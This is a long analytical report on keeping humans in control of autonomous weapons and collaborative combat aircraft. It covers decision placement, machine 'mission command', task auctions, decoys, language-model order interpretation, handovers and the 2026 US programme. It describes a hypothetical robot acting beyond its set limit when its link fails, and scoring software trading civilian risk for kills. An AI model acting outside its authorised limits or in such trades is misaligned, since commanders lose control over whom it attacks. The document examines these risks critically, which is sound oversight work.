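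Verney and Vinçotte, retired French air force officers who work for Airbus, would let software propose battle management options to a fighter crew, who could choose another option or veto the plan. They would take the human out of the loop only in "exceptional but defined" situations, such as defence against missiles, when people have no time for sound judgement, and then only for a limited time and under fixed, tested rules. They think systems that learn are probably undesirable for real-time use unless they pass the same kind of validation. Airbus has a commercial interest in such systems, but these limits are more cautious than that interest alone would suggest. Someone would still have to make the difficult decision about which situations count as exceptions.

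The software that chooses the target may not be on the aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that people look for autonomy in the drone and overlook the software that assigns drones to targets. Under current US policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. Suppose a program in an operations centre picks a target and sends its coordinates to a simple drone, which flies there and explodes. If nobody intervenes, the program and drone together meet the definition, though neither does alone, because the program carries no explosive and the drone doesn't select its target. Bondar and Mande would count the program as a weapon system in its own right, which is more useful for working out who decided than inspecting the drone.

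The definition may change. The Pentagon last updated the policy in January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision within 90 days. On 24 July, the legal website Just Security described the revision as still pending.

### How early can the decision come?

Judging a target well before the strike is normal in air warfare. A planner may study a bunker for weeks before a cruise missile flies to it with no further human decision. Rules on identification also allow for this. In a reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, Italy insisted on positive identification during the mission planning and execution phase only for dynamic targets, which leaves room to identify a planned target earlier.

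The planner in the bunker case has decided about a particular attack because he knows what the missile will hit. It is harder to say this of someone who launches a weapon to search an area for a type of target, as the Harpy does for radars. The size of the area and the length of the search make a big difference. Suppose, for illustration, that radars the planners don't know about, but which the weapon would mistake for its target, appear at an average rate of one per hour in every 10,000 square kilometres.

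- A search of 100 square kilometres for 20 minutes covers about 33 square-kilometre-hours. The expected number of mistaken matches is about 0.003, or one in every 300 missions.
- A search of 10,000 square kilometres for six hours covers 60,000 square-kilometre-hours. The expected number is six.

Both searches use the same weapon and software. In the smaller search, a planner who has located one enemy radar has come close to deciding to attack that radar. The planner of the larger search has approved a policy of attacking whatever matches, and cannot know which objects the weapon will reach.

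A workable test is whether the planner had evidence about the particular objects that could be hit, and good reason to expect that evidence to remain accurate until impact. A photograph of a lone missile launcher is good evidence for a few minutes, but may be worthless once the launcher parks beside a school. A bridge stays where it is, but the people on it change. If the evidence is likely to go out of date before impact, someone needs to check again before release, or the weapon needs a tighter time limit.

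This test need not rule out automatic defence against a volley of ballistic missiles, even though nobody considers each missile separately. Very little else flies like a ballistic missile, so the planner knows a lot about every object the system might hit. A general instruction is less troubling when the target has few lookalikes. Military trucks in a town have many, so an instruction to attack them is too general to count as a decision about any one truck.

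The Pentagon's measure of error is less helpful because fewer strikes count as mistakes when operators define their intended targets more broadly. The 2012 version of its policy, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, defined an "unintended engagement" as damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If operators intend to attack every matching radar, a strike on any one of them would hardly count as unintended unless it caused such collateral damage.

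### An unidentified contact

Suppose a radar aircraft is directing two crewed fighters and four armed collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) to protect a tanker. The CCAs take their tasks from the lead fighter pilot. A contact appears 180 kilometres from the tanker and flies straight towards it at 15 kilometres a minute. It does not answer electronic challenges and matches no flight plan. It could be an enemy fighter, an airliner with a failed transponder, or a damaged friendly aircraft. The commander wants a decision before it comes within 60 kilometres of the tanker, which leaves eight minutes.

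The radar aircraft's crew detects and tracks the contact in every arrangement. The later decisions move.

| Decision | Central control | Distributed control | Pre-delegated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending aircraft to investigate | Operations centre | Battle manager on the radar aircraft | Lead pilot |
| Declaring it hostile | Operations centre | Battle manager | Lead pilot, using the commander's criteria |
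| Accepting the risk to civilians | Operations centre, during the event | Battle manager, within limits set by the centre | Commander, when choosing the area and hours |
| Choosing the aircraft and weapon | Battle manager | Lead pilot | Lead pilot |
| Approving release | Operations centre | Battle manager | Lead pilot, if the conditions are met |
| Aborting | Centre, battle manager or lead pilot | Battle manager or lead pilot, or the centre if it intervenes | Lead pilot, or anyone who can still reach him |

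Under central control, the crew spends two minutes checking the contact and then asks for permission with six minutes remaining. If the approval cell takes ten minutes on average to respond, as a moderately busy one did in the earlier queueing example, the answer will probably come too late unless the request jumps the queue. But the centre has one important advantage, which is that its staff can telephone civilian air traffic controllers, who may be looking for a missing airliner.

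Under distributed control, the battle manager can send two of the CCAs for a closer look without risking a crew. If they are 90 kilometres from the contact and fly towards it at its speed, they will reach it in three minutes. That leaves three minutes to study the pictures and decide. If the pictures show airline markings, the battle manager calls off the interception. If they show a hostile fighter carrying missiles, the manager approves an attack, and the lead pilot chooses which aircraft will fire. This arrangement gets the most out of the CCAs, but it depends on working links from them to the pilot and from the pilot to the radar aircraft.

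Under pre-delegated control, suppose the commander has authorised an attack if the contact is inside a marked zone before 14:00, does not answer challenges, is closing on the tanker, and is emitting signals from a type of radar used by enemy fighters. If all these conditions are met, the lead pilot can attack without calling anyone. An airliner would fail the last condition, so the order would not authorise him to attack, and he would need to look closer or ask.

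A damaged friendly aircraft is more likely to be attacked by mistake if an ally flies the same type of fighter as the enemy. If its radio and transponder have failed but its radar is still on, and it is heading for the tanker because it is short of fuel, it could meet every condition for an attack. The lead pilot might see smoke or empty weapon racks and hold fire even though the order permits an attack. If the commander had given the same authority to the CCAs' mission autonomy, the software would hold fire only if someone had made smoke or empty racks a reason to stop in advance, and had given it a sensor that could recognise them.

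## Can a machine follow a commander's intent?

Under mission command, a subordinate must understand the purpose of an order, notice when the order no longer serves that purpose, use initiative within the commander's limits, and answer for the result. A lead pilot who sees smoke trailing from a supposedly hostile aircraft and holds fire does the first three within seconds and can explain himself afterwards. Software cannot answer for the result, so people must still do that, but whether software can do the first three is disputed.

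### The argument over machine subordinates

In CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, Benjamin Jensen and three colonels argue that "centralized command and decentralized execution must work in and through algorithms". They reason that a fighter pilot already has more information than she can handle, so she cannot steer several CCAs as well. She must instead give them tasks and let them use initiative within the limits of the mission. In one example, a flight leader who meets more enemy fighters than she expected orders her CCAs to jam and harass them while the crewed aircraft pull back to reassess.

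Galey draws on a 1996 Marine Corps publication that defines command as the authority and responsibility to make decisions, and control as the regulation of forces under uncertain conditions. He takes this to mean that command is an inherently human function, which control supports. The doctrine is older than any CCA, so it shows how Marines think about command but very little about what software can do. It also conflicts with Jensen's position less than its wording suggests. In Jensen's example, the flight leader decides to withdraw and chooses what the CCAs will do, so she is still commanding in the Marine Corps sense, and the algorithms carry out her decision.

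Robert Bunker, a security scholar, went further in 2020. In a passage in Small Wars Journal's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, he wrote that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control). Machines feel no fear or camaraderie and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. It isn't obvious why an aircraft would need these to protect a tanker, but the objection is stronger if such feelings help keep a person working towards the commander's purpose when the written order no longer covers the situation. Bunker did not want to exclude machines altogether, and according to AUSA, the US Army association that published his paper, he called for a "full-on review" of how they would operate under mission command.

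*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for machine subordinates. It takes six principles of mission command that Western armies commonly list and revises Bunker's view of whether each can apply to a machine.

| Principle | Bunker's rating | Rating by Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
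| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They support the higher ratings with a fictional story in which an uncrewed ground vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he picks the partly concealed one. He tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends the commander a message, which fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, and he approves once the message reaches him.

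The vehicle's good behaviour is invented, so the story is better read as a specification than as evidence. It is also an easy case, since any commander would have approved the detour and nobody had to decide whether to shoot. A rule that gives a machine more freedom when it cannot reach its commander may suit an ambulance, but it would be dangerous on an armed aircraft because an enemy could loosen the aircraft's limits by jamming its radio.

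The "yes" for risk acceptance is doubtful too. The vehicle can calculate the risk, but the commander accepted it when he chose the route and the 5% limit.

### From a purpose to instructions

The commander translated part of his intent into a number when he set that limit. Most systems need far more translation. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) calls this the "intent-to-command" problem. Methods for planning drone missions generally need goals, constraints and costs in a form that a computer can use, and the operator has to write them.

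Suppose a commander's intent is to keep a tanker safe until 16:00 so that a strike force can refuel on its way home. Before uncrewed aircraft can act on that intent, engineers need a library of behaviours, such as flying in formation, searching an area, jamming a radar or intercepting an aircraft. Jensen and his co-authors expect pilots to assign "preconstructed mission sets" of this kind as the threat changes. The software can choose and combine behaviours from the library, but it cannot use one that nobody put there.

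A commander can also give a drone weighted goals. An escort drone might score one point for every minute it spends within 20 kilometres of the tanker and ten points for every enemy aircraft it destroys. Hard limits then rule out some actions whatever the score. The drone must stay inside a marked zone, fire only at listed types of aircraft, and stop at 16:00. These limits matter because a high enough score elsewhere can outweigh any penalty. If hitting a civilian aircraft only loses the drone 100 points, the software may select an attack that risks hitting one if it would destroy enough enemy aircraft. A hard limit prevents that trade, but limits can conflict. A drone that has to stay close to the tanker and out of a neutral country must break one rule if the tanker strays across the border, so someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

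Nothing in this corresponds to the words "so that a strike force can refuel". If the strike force lands elsewhere at 15:00, a human escort who hears about it will see that the tanker no longer has a reason to stay in danger and will suggest leaving. The drone will keep collecting points until 16:00 unless an engineer has made the landing a condition for stopping.

### Three aircraft divide three tasks

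When several aircraft share a mission, their software also has to divide the tasks among them. One common method is an auction, in which each aircraft bids for tasks based on a measure such as flying time. Suppose a lead pilot gives three CCAs three tasks: escort the tanker, jam a radar that guides enemy missiles towards the tanker, and inspect an unidentified contact. The table shows each aircraft's flying time to each task in minutes.

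| Aircraft | Escort | Jam | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 11 | 7 |

If the closest available aircraft and task are always paired first, A takes the escort, C the inspection and B the jamming, for a total of 23 minutes. An auction can do better. It gives each task a price, measured in minutes and starting at zero. An aircraft without a task adds each task's price to its flying time and picks the task with the lowest total. It then raises that task's price by the difference between its two lowest totals, plus one minute so that ties cannot stall the bidding. Any aircraft that already held the task loses it and bids again.

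1. A's totals are 4, 6 and 9. It takes the escort and raises the price to 3.
2. B's totals are 8, 12 and 10. It takes the escort from A and raises the price to 6.
3. C's totals are 14, 11 and 7. It takes the inspection and raises that price to 5.
4. A's totals are now 10, 6 and 14, so it takes the jamming. Every aircraft has a task and the auction ends.

The total is 18 minutes, the lowest for any of the six possible arrangements. The aircraft need to exchange only bids and prices, so they can do this without a headquarters.

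Suppose the enemy shoots down B. The quickest way to do two of the tasks takes 11 minutes, with A escorting and C inspecting. That plan leaves the radar unjammed because it is far away, although the commander may consider it the main danger to the tanker. The commander could prevent this by adding a penalty of 20 minutes for skipping the escort, 20 for skipping the jamming, and five for skipping the inspection. A would then jam, C would escort, and nobody would inspect the contact, because this plan scores 19 and the one that ignores the radar scores 31. The three penalties reflect more of the commander's intent than the bidding does, and a person has to choose them.

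### Language models that interpret orders

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could take over some of this translation. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator writes that he needs to check some houses because one might be on fire. The system writes code to plan a search by several drones, then returns the locations and pictures of any incidents. It is impressive that the operator can state a concern without supplying waypoints. But his request, like the order to "go help Americans", leaves little doubt about what would count as success.

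Engineers often use "intent" to mean something much narrower than a commander does. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns speech into one of 13 permitted "intents", such as "survey", "land" or "abort", and the name of a drone or team. The researchers tested it on synthetic speech in 11 regional accents and deliberately left the drone's name out of some commands. In clean audio, the best version identified the command correctly 91.5% of the time, but got both the command and the target right only 70.5% of the time. With background noise, the second figure fell to 62.9%. Numbers were a particular problem, since "drone two" can be transcribed as "drone too".

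These figures are weak evidence of what the best language models can do, because the team chose a small one that could run locally, without the delay of a cloud service. But they explain why the design leaves task planning to conventional software and checks commands before carrying them out. The system executes a command if its confidence score is above an upper threshold, asks the operator to repeat it if the score is below a lower one, and asks for confirmation if the score is in between. The language model produces this score itself, so the system can still execute a misunderstood command if the model rates it highly. The system also asks for confirmation of every "abort", which makes sense when the main worry is ending a mission by accident. For an aircraft about to fire, the order to attack should require confirmation, and "abort" should normally work at once.

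The Pentagon has tried a similar division of labour. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reported in February that two companies had included an OpenAI model in successful entries to a $100 million contest for software to command drone swarms. People familiar with the matter said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, with no part in flying the drones or integrating weapons, and no targeting authority. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced on 19 November that it had advanced the programme, which aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet. Keeping the translator away from targeting authority is sensible but incomplete protection, because a correct instruction sent to the wrong armed drone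 can still change who gets attacked.

Other designs show the difference between translating an order and judging what it requires. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes extracting the higher commander's intent and the stated tasks from the text of an order. It defines "inferred tasks" as additional tasks that a commander judges necessary to achieve the intent. Copying the stated purpose is much easier than working out what else it requires. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for spacecraft rendezvous, has its language model fill in only part of the mission specification, much as a careful staff officer leaves a blank and asks. Later planning stages preserve whatever the model enters, so an early guess would become part of the order.

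Any test of whether software has understood an order requires an exact record of what the operator meant. *OrbitTAMP* obtains this record by writing the mission specification first and generating the command from it. This measures how well a model recovers an intention that somebody has already made precise, but a real commander may not yet have decided what he would want if the tanker had to leave early.

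Some researchers claim much more. In *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025), a study of opposing teams of ground robots, the model "evolves into a central commander" that combines situational awareness with tactical planning. This claim is about planning, since the model has no authority over anyone. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes the effectiveness and practical usability of language models in such systems as "largely unexplored". Language models can probably restate a purpose and suggest what follows from it. These projects provide much less evidence that a model's plans will continue to serve that purpose while an enemy tries to mislead it.

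### An escort that follows a decoy

The tanker's escort shows how an enemy might do that. A contact that looks like an enemy fighter appears at the edge of the marked zone and turns away. The escort's software estimates a 90% chance of destroying it, worth nine points on average, and deducts eight points for the eight minutes the chase will take it away from the tanker, so the escort gives chase. The contact is a decoy, and five minutes later real fighters arrive from the other side and find the tanker alone. The tanker is lost even though the escort stayed within its limits and followed its scoring correctly.

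A human wingman would probably wonder why a lone fighter had come just close enough to be seen. He might chase it for a minute, then turn back because an attacker would want to draw off the escort. But people take bait too. Jensen and his co-authors recall that after the Battle of Britain, the RAF used new methods to bait German fighters into combat. A wingman who recognises the trick can at least warn the others by radio, while drones with the same software will tend to repeat the mistake until someone changes the software.

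A narrower task would defeat this decoy. If the escort may never go more than 20 kilometres from the tanker, the decoy cannot lure it further. However, an enemy fighter whose missiles reach 100 kilometres could then attack the tanker from beyond that limit, and the escort could not pursue it.

Requiring the escort to ask before leaving is more flexible. It stays close unless the lead pilot lets it go, so a human makes the decision that the software handles worst. This requires a working link and a pilot with time to think, and an enemy can use up that time by sending decoys, each of which can trigger a request.

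The engineers could also improve the objective by scoring the tanker's survival instead of kills. Suppose the risk of losing the tanker is 20% if the escort stays when the contact is a real attacker, 30% if it chases a decoy, and close to zero otherwise. If p is the probability that the contact is real, the risk is 0.2p for staying and 0.3(1 − p) for chasing, so chasing is safer only when p is above 0.6. At 50%, the escort should stay, because staying carries a 10% risk and chasing carries 15%. This objective is much closer to what the commander wanted, but the escort's choice now depends on p, and the enemy will design the decoy to make p look high.

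The best arrangement is probably to keep the escort within a short distance of the tanker unless the lead pilot lifts that limit, and to give him the improved score as advice. That way, if the link or the estimate fails, the escort is still beside the tanker.

### Confidence in place of trust

Because commanders trust their human subordinates, they accept the risk of bad decisions. C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) reported that Jensen told a panel that at one level mission command "really is a management of trust". Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust between a commander and a machine cannot be mutual, and they replace mutual trust with the commander's confidence that the machine will perform reliably within defined bounds.

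This can be enough for a familiar task, but it doesn't extend as far as trust in a person. A commander who knows a pilot well will rely on her judgement in a situation that neither of them has seen. Test results support confidence only in conditions reasonably like those of the tests, and a software update may make some results obsolete. People can also misread a machine's behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers take this for loyalty and start treating the vehicle like a working dog, but it follows the sergeant because a quirk in its programming gives extra weight to a familiar radio beacon.

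War on the Rocks published a proposal to record how army leaders make decisions, so that algorithms can adapt to context and make mission command possible in human-machine teams. Such records would help software imitate common decisions, but they would contain fewer examples of the unusual ones, when a good officer departs from an order that no longer makes sense.

Software can already adjust a route or exchange tasks within fixed bounds, and it may do this faster and more consistently than a tired crew. The hard part of disciplined initiative is that it sometimes means breaking an instruction to serve its purpose. Engineers can list the permitted departures in advance, but the list is then just a further set of instructions. Or they can let the software find its own departures, and the commander then has to accept behaviour that nobody has tested. Hepworth and colleagues lean towards the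 second course. They doubt that anyone can predict a machine's actions in every circumstance, so they would shape its constraints and preferences to match the ethical, legal and military factors that guide a commander, and train people and machines together. This is a reasonable risk when the machine is choosing a road, but a list of permitted departures is safer when it is choosing whom to attack, even though the list will sometimes leave the aircraft doing nothing when a person would have acted.

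### Is "mission command" the right name?

A pilot can give software something that looks like a mission-type order: it sets a goal and some limits but no method. The resemblance is useful, but it covers only the form of the order, and mission command also depends on what the subordinate does when the order fails. "Tasking within limits" would describe the present arrangement better than "mission command". Hepworth and colleagues' slogan, "human command, AI-supported control", is also more accurate than their suggestion that robots should have an equivalent of rank.

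The Forge's *Autonomous systems auftragstaktik and governance* makes the more modest claim that autonomous systems will have to fit into forces that already work by mission command. A wing commander can exercise mission command over a flight leader who has CCAs, and the flight leader can interpret the commander's intent and turn it into tasks for the CCAs.

The name matters in practice because commanders who use mission command deliberately leave gaps in their orders. A good subordinate fills those gaps by working out what the commander would want. With a CCA, an engineer may have filled them months earlier by choosing a default setting, and the commander needs to know that setting before leaving anything out.

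## Who should control an uncrewed combat aircraft in flight?

In the tanker examples, the lead pilot gave the CCAs their tasks and decided when they could fire. A battle manager in a radar aircraft, an operator on the ground or staff at a distant command centre could also do this. "Control" covers supervising the aircraft's safety, giving it tasks, permitting it to fire and deciding which formation it belongs to. These jobs can be divided among different people.

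| Controller | What the person sees | Link to the CCA | Main cause of delay | If the controller is killed or cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of a nearby fighter | The fighter's own sensors, the CCA's reports and data from other aircraft | Short radio link | The pilot's attention, especially in a fight | A few CCAs lose their controller, probably mid-fight |
| Battle manager in a radar aircraft | Most aircraft within a few hundred kilometres | Longer direct radio link | Other demands on the crew | Many CCAs lose their controller, and the fighters lose their shared picture |
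| Ground operator | Only what the links deliver | Direct radio nearby, a relay or satellite further away | Working out the situation from a screen | The CCAs lose their controller until another station takes over |
| Distant command centre | The whole theatre and secret intelligence, but little local detail | Satellites and relays | Staff approval | Nobody can move CCAs between distant formations |

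### How far each controller can reach

Direct radio links need a nearly straight path, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. In normal air, antennas at heights of h₁ and h₂ metres can link at distances up to about 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. A ground antenna 10 metres high can reach a CCA at 9,000 metres from about 400 kilometres away. If the CCA drops to 300 metres to hide from enemy radar, the limit falls to about 84 kilometres. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could still reach it from about 460 kilometres. Hills, jamming and weak transmitters shorten all these distances.

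A controller needs a relay or a satellite to reach an aircraft beyond the horizon. A command sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit travels about 72,000 kilometres, which takes a quarter of a second, and the reply takes just as long. A CCA flying at 15 kilometres a minute covers about 120 metres in that half second. The delay would make the aircraft hard to steer by hand in a close fight, but it matters little for an order such as "jam that radar", because the software does the flying. Equipment adds some delay to the signal's travel time, and people usually add much more.

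The fighter pilot is closest to the fight but has the least attention to spare. In the transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, described how pilots reacted to the controls in simulators. At first they wanted to see and direct everything the CCA did. After watching it perform a task hundreds of times, they asked for less information and gave it brief instructions, like plays in American football. This suits a busy pilot, but one who has stopped watching the details may be slow to notice a mistake.

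A radar aircraft has a crew, so one person can manage the CCAs while another talks to the fighters. But radar aircraft are large and scarce, and an enemy has strong reason to hunt them.

Ground stations are easier to duplicate. Air Force Times reported that one of the American prototypes, the YFQ-42A, carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours in February 2026. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reported in *Anduril a F-22 Raptor* that the US Air Force tested portable control stations in August for use at dispersed bases. An operator at one of these stations can also go off shift mid-mission, unlike a fighter pilot.

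### CSIS's three campaigns

In their CSIS study, Benjamin Jensen and his co-authors match controllers to missions by imagining a regional war. After 30 days, an American-led coalition and an equally capable enemy face each other across a static front, and neither controls the air. The coalition considers three campaigns: fighting for air superiority (counterair), attacking the enemy's supplies and transport (interdiction), or helping its troops break through at the front (close air support).

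CSIS favours a controller close to the fight when a mission depends more on quick reactions than on concentrating forces from a wide area. When concentration matters more, it favours a command centre.

| Mission | Controller CSIS favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive counterair: seeking out enemy aircraft and air defences | Fighter pilot | The enemy's numbers and tactics can change suddenly |
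| Defensive counterair: stopping aircraft and missiles | Radar aircraft or ground command centre | Aircraft have to work with ships and missile batteries over a large area |
| Interdiction of supply routes and depots | Command centre | Planners choose the targets and combine several kinds of weapon |
| Armed reconnaissance: searching an area for mobile targets | Fighter pilot | Nobody knows beforehand exactly where the targets are |
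| Close air support | Controller with the troops on the ground | The ground battle changes quickly |

In the interdiction example, a destroyer and an army battery fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at an important target. The command centre sends CCAs to protect the missiles from enemy fighters, which leaves human pilots free for other missions. In the close air support example, enemy troops try to break out of a beach landing and seize an airport. A forward controller, who normally talks pilots onto targets, takes control of the CCAs himself. He is a fifth possible controller, and he sees the troops in front of him better than anyone in the air but may know very little about enemy fighters.

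The study's arguments are based on invented battles, and it does not measure how many aircraft each arrangement would lose, how many targets it would miss, or how often it would attack the wrong ones. It also assumes that both sides can still support their forces from space and through computer networks, which favours the command centre because it depends more than the other controllers on long-distance links. A mission can also change category during a flight. If a supply convoy scatters into a forest, the interdiction mission becomes a search for mobile targets, and by CSIS's reasoning a fighter pilot should take over.

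CSIS calls for exercises and war games to test its ideas. Aerospace America describes a flight trial at Eglin Air Force Base in which an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58 drones against two opponents beyond visual range. The testers wanted to know how much the drones added to the pilots' workload and how well the pilots understood what was happening. They made recommendations for cockpit displays, but the account gives no workload figures. They also tested only one kind of controller. A fair comparison would fly the same mission with the controller in different places, cut some of the links partway through, and compare the losses and mistakes.

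Until someone does that, CSIS's choices are a reasonable starting point for missions where the links are likely to work. If the long-distance links may fail, the controller should be within direct radio range of the CCAs, even for interdiction. The command centre can still decide which formation gets the aircraft, because it can do that before takeoff.

### Handing over an aircraft

CCAs do not have to take off from the same bases as the fighters they accompany, so someone other than the fighter pilots has to manage them until the aircraft meet. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen (not the Jensen of the CSIS study) commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how the US Air Force should use CCAs. He told the AFA panel that no single operator would manage a CCA throughout its flight, and that dozens of people might deal with it.

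Control of a CCA could change hands four times in an ordinary mission. A ground operator launches it, and a battle manager guides it to the meeting point. A fighter pilot takes it into combat, then passes it to another pilot when he leaves to refuel. A ground operator brings it home. Reaper crews already do something similar when a team near the runway launches the aircraft and passes it to a crew elsewhere, but they are not usually under attack at the time.

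The panel did not describe a handover procedure for CCAs. A safe one would need at least four steps:

1. The current controller offers the aircraft and sends the next controller its fuel state, weapons, task, limits and any permission to fire.
2. The next controller checks that the link works and accepts.
3. The aircraft records the new controller, cancels any permission to fire that the old one gave, and notifies them both.
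4. The new controller confirms the existing task or gives another, and renews the permission to fire if it is still needed.

The handover can still fail if a message gets lost. If the notice in step 3 reaches the old controller but not the new one, each may think the other is in charge. If it reaches only the new one, the old controller may keep sending orders. Cancelling the permission to fire makes both failures less dangerous, but it would interrupt an attack in progress, so controllers should avoid handing over an aircraft when it is about to shoot.

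Orders can also arrive late. Suppose the old controller orders an attack at 14:00:00, but a congested relay delays the message. At 14:00:05 a new controller takes over and immediately orders the aircraft to hold fire. The attack order arrives at 14:00:10. If the software follows the latest message received, the aircraft will attack. One solution is to number each period of control. If the old controller's orders are marked 7 and the new controller's are marked 8, the aircraft can reject any order marked 7 after the handover. It should still obey an authenticated order to hold fire, whatever its number, since several people can safely share the power to stop an attack.

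Numbering cannot settle a real disagreement between two people with authority. In one of CSIS's examples, F-35s and their CCAs are hunting enemy aircraft when a command post learns that enemy fighters are heading for a valuable friendly aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post can reassign the CCAs to protect that aircraft, which leaves the F-35s at greater risk. Suppose the flight leader has just told the same CCAs to jam an enemy patrol that is closing on her. Both orders make sense, and the software has no good way to choose between them.

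The command post should send its order to the flight leader, who can tell the command post about the enemy patrol before she releases the CCAs. If the command post still wants them, she has to comply. Going through her may take half a minute, but the delay would rarely matter, because at 15 kilometres a minute the CCAs would need nearly half an hour to cover 400 kilometres. Only one person would also be giving the aircraft orders at any time. If the command post cannot reach her, the CCAs should stay with her, because she is relying on them and might not know they had left.

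With so many controllers, investigators will need a record of who gave each order. Matthew Jensen said that software engineers had been searching through code to explain what the aircraft did, which was no use in a pilots' debriefing. He would like to ask a language model why the aircraft acted as it did. A plausible explanation can be wrong, so pilots would still need the log of orders and handovers at the debriefing.

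### The American programme in December 2026

The US Air Force has ordered two types of CCA into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, began flight tests in August and October 2025. The service announced the production awards in June 2026, along with a plan to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the service has since raised its target to 500 by 2032, out of an eventual fleet of 1,000.

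The Air Force buys the mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. It owns a set of technical standards, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which define how the software connects to an aircraft, so that one company's program can run on another company's airframe. Early in 2026 it had two suppliers. Collins Aerospace's software flew on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026). The June contracts brought the number of companies to six and gave three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) money to compete in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

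In February 2026 a Fury switched software in mid-flight. Shield AI's Hivemind carried out a series of test tasks, then Anduril's own software repeated them. Brigadier General David Epperson told the AFA panel that cockpit controls will stay the same when the software changes. This will save retraining but could mislead a pilot, because the same button on her tablet may produce different behaviour under different programs. She needs to know which program is running and how its default settings differ.

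The F-22 is the first fighter the Air Force intends to use as an airborne controller. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone standing in for a CCA, on a mock mission (TWZ, *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*). The pilot used a tablet-like display connected to the F-22's existing systems, along with new data links and radios, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*. A year later, an F-22 pilot became the first fighter pilot to control one of the new CCAs, a YFQ-44A, in flight.

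Control from the F-35 is less advanced. An Air Force assessment quoted in Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force achieves breakthrough in pilot drone teaming with F-22 test* calls integration with the F-35A and three other fighters "an emerging consideration". D'Urso (2026) reports in *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II and F-15E Strike Eagle* that an FQ-42 has flown in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E to prepare for later control trials. In the first flights with crewed fighters, in summer 2026, the fighters did not direct the drones, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026).

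The October 2026 test involved one pilot and one CCA, so it is a poor guide to missions with several controllers. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or the software, so it is impossible to tell how much the pilot decided. "Attack that aircraft from the north" and "protect me" are both high-level orders, but the second leaves far more to the software.

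### Who permits the shot

Both American CCAs have now fired missiles. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a simulated target (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, which Rogoway (2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*) considers a first for an aircraft of this kind. Both types were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December (Airforce Technology, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

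A person on the ground gave the order to fire in July, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*. The software had found the target and worked out how to intercept it, and it released the missile once the order came. The Air Force's release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), does not give the operator's location. It states that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". But it also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, as saying that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

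These statements are compatible if the pilot approves an attack on a particular aircraft and the software then handles the launch. They are also compatible if the pilot approves attacks on any aircraft that meets certain conditions inside a marked zone and the software decides which aircraft meet them, which would be pre-delegation. It is unclear from the release which arrangement White meant.

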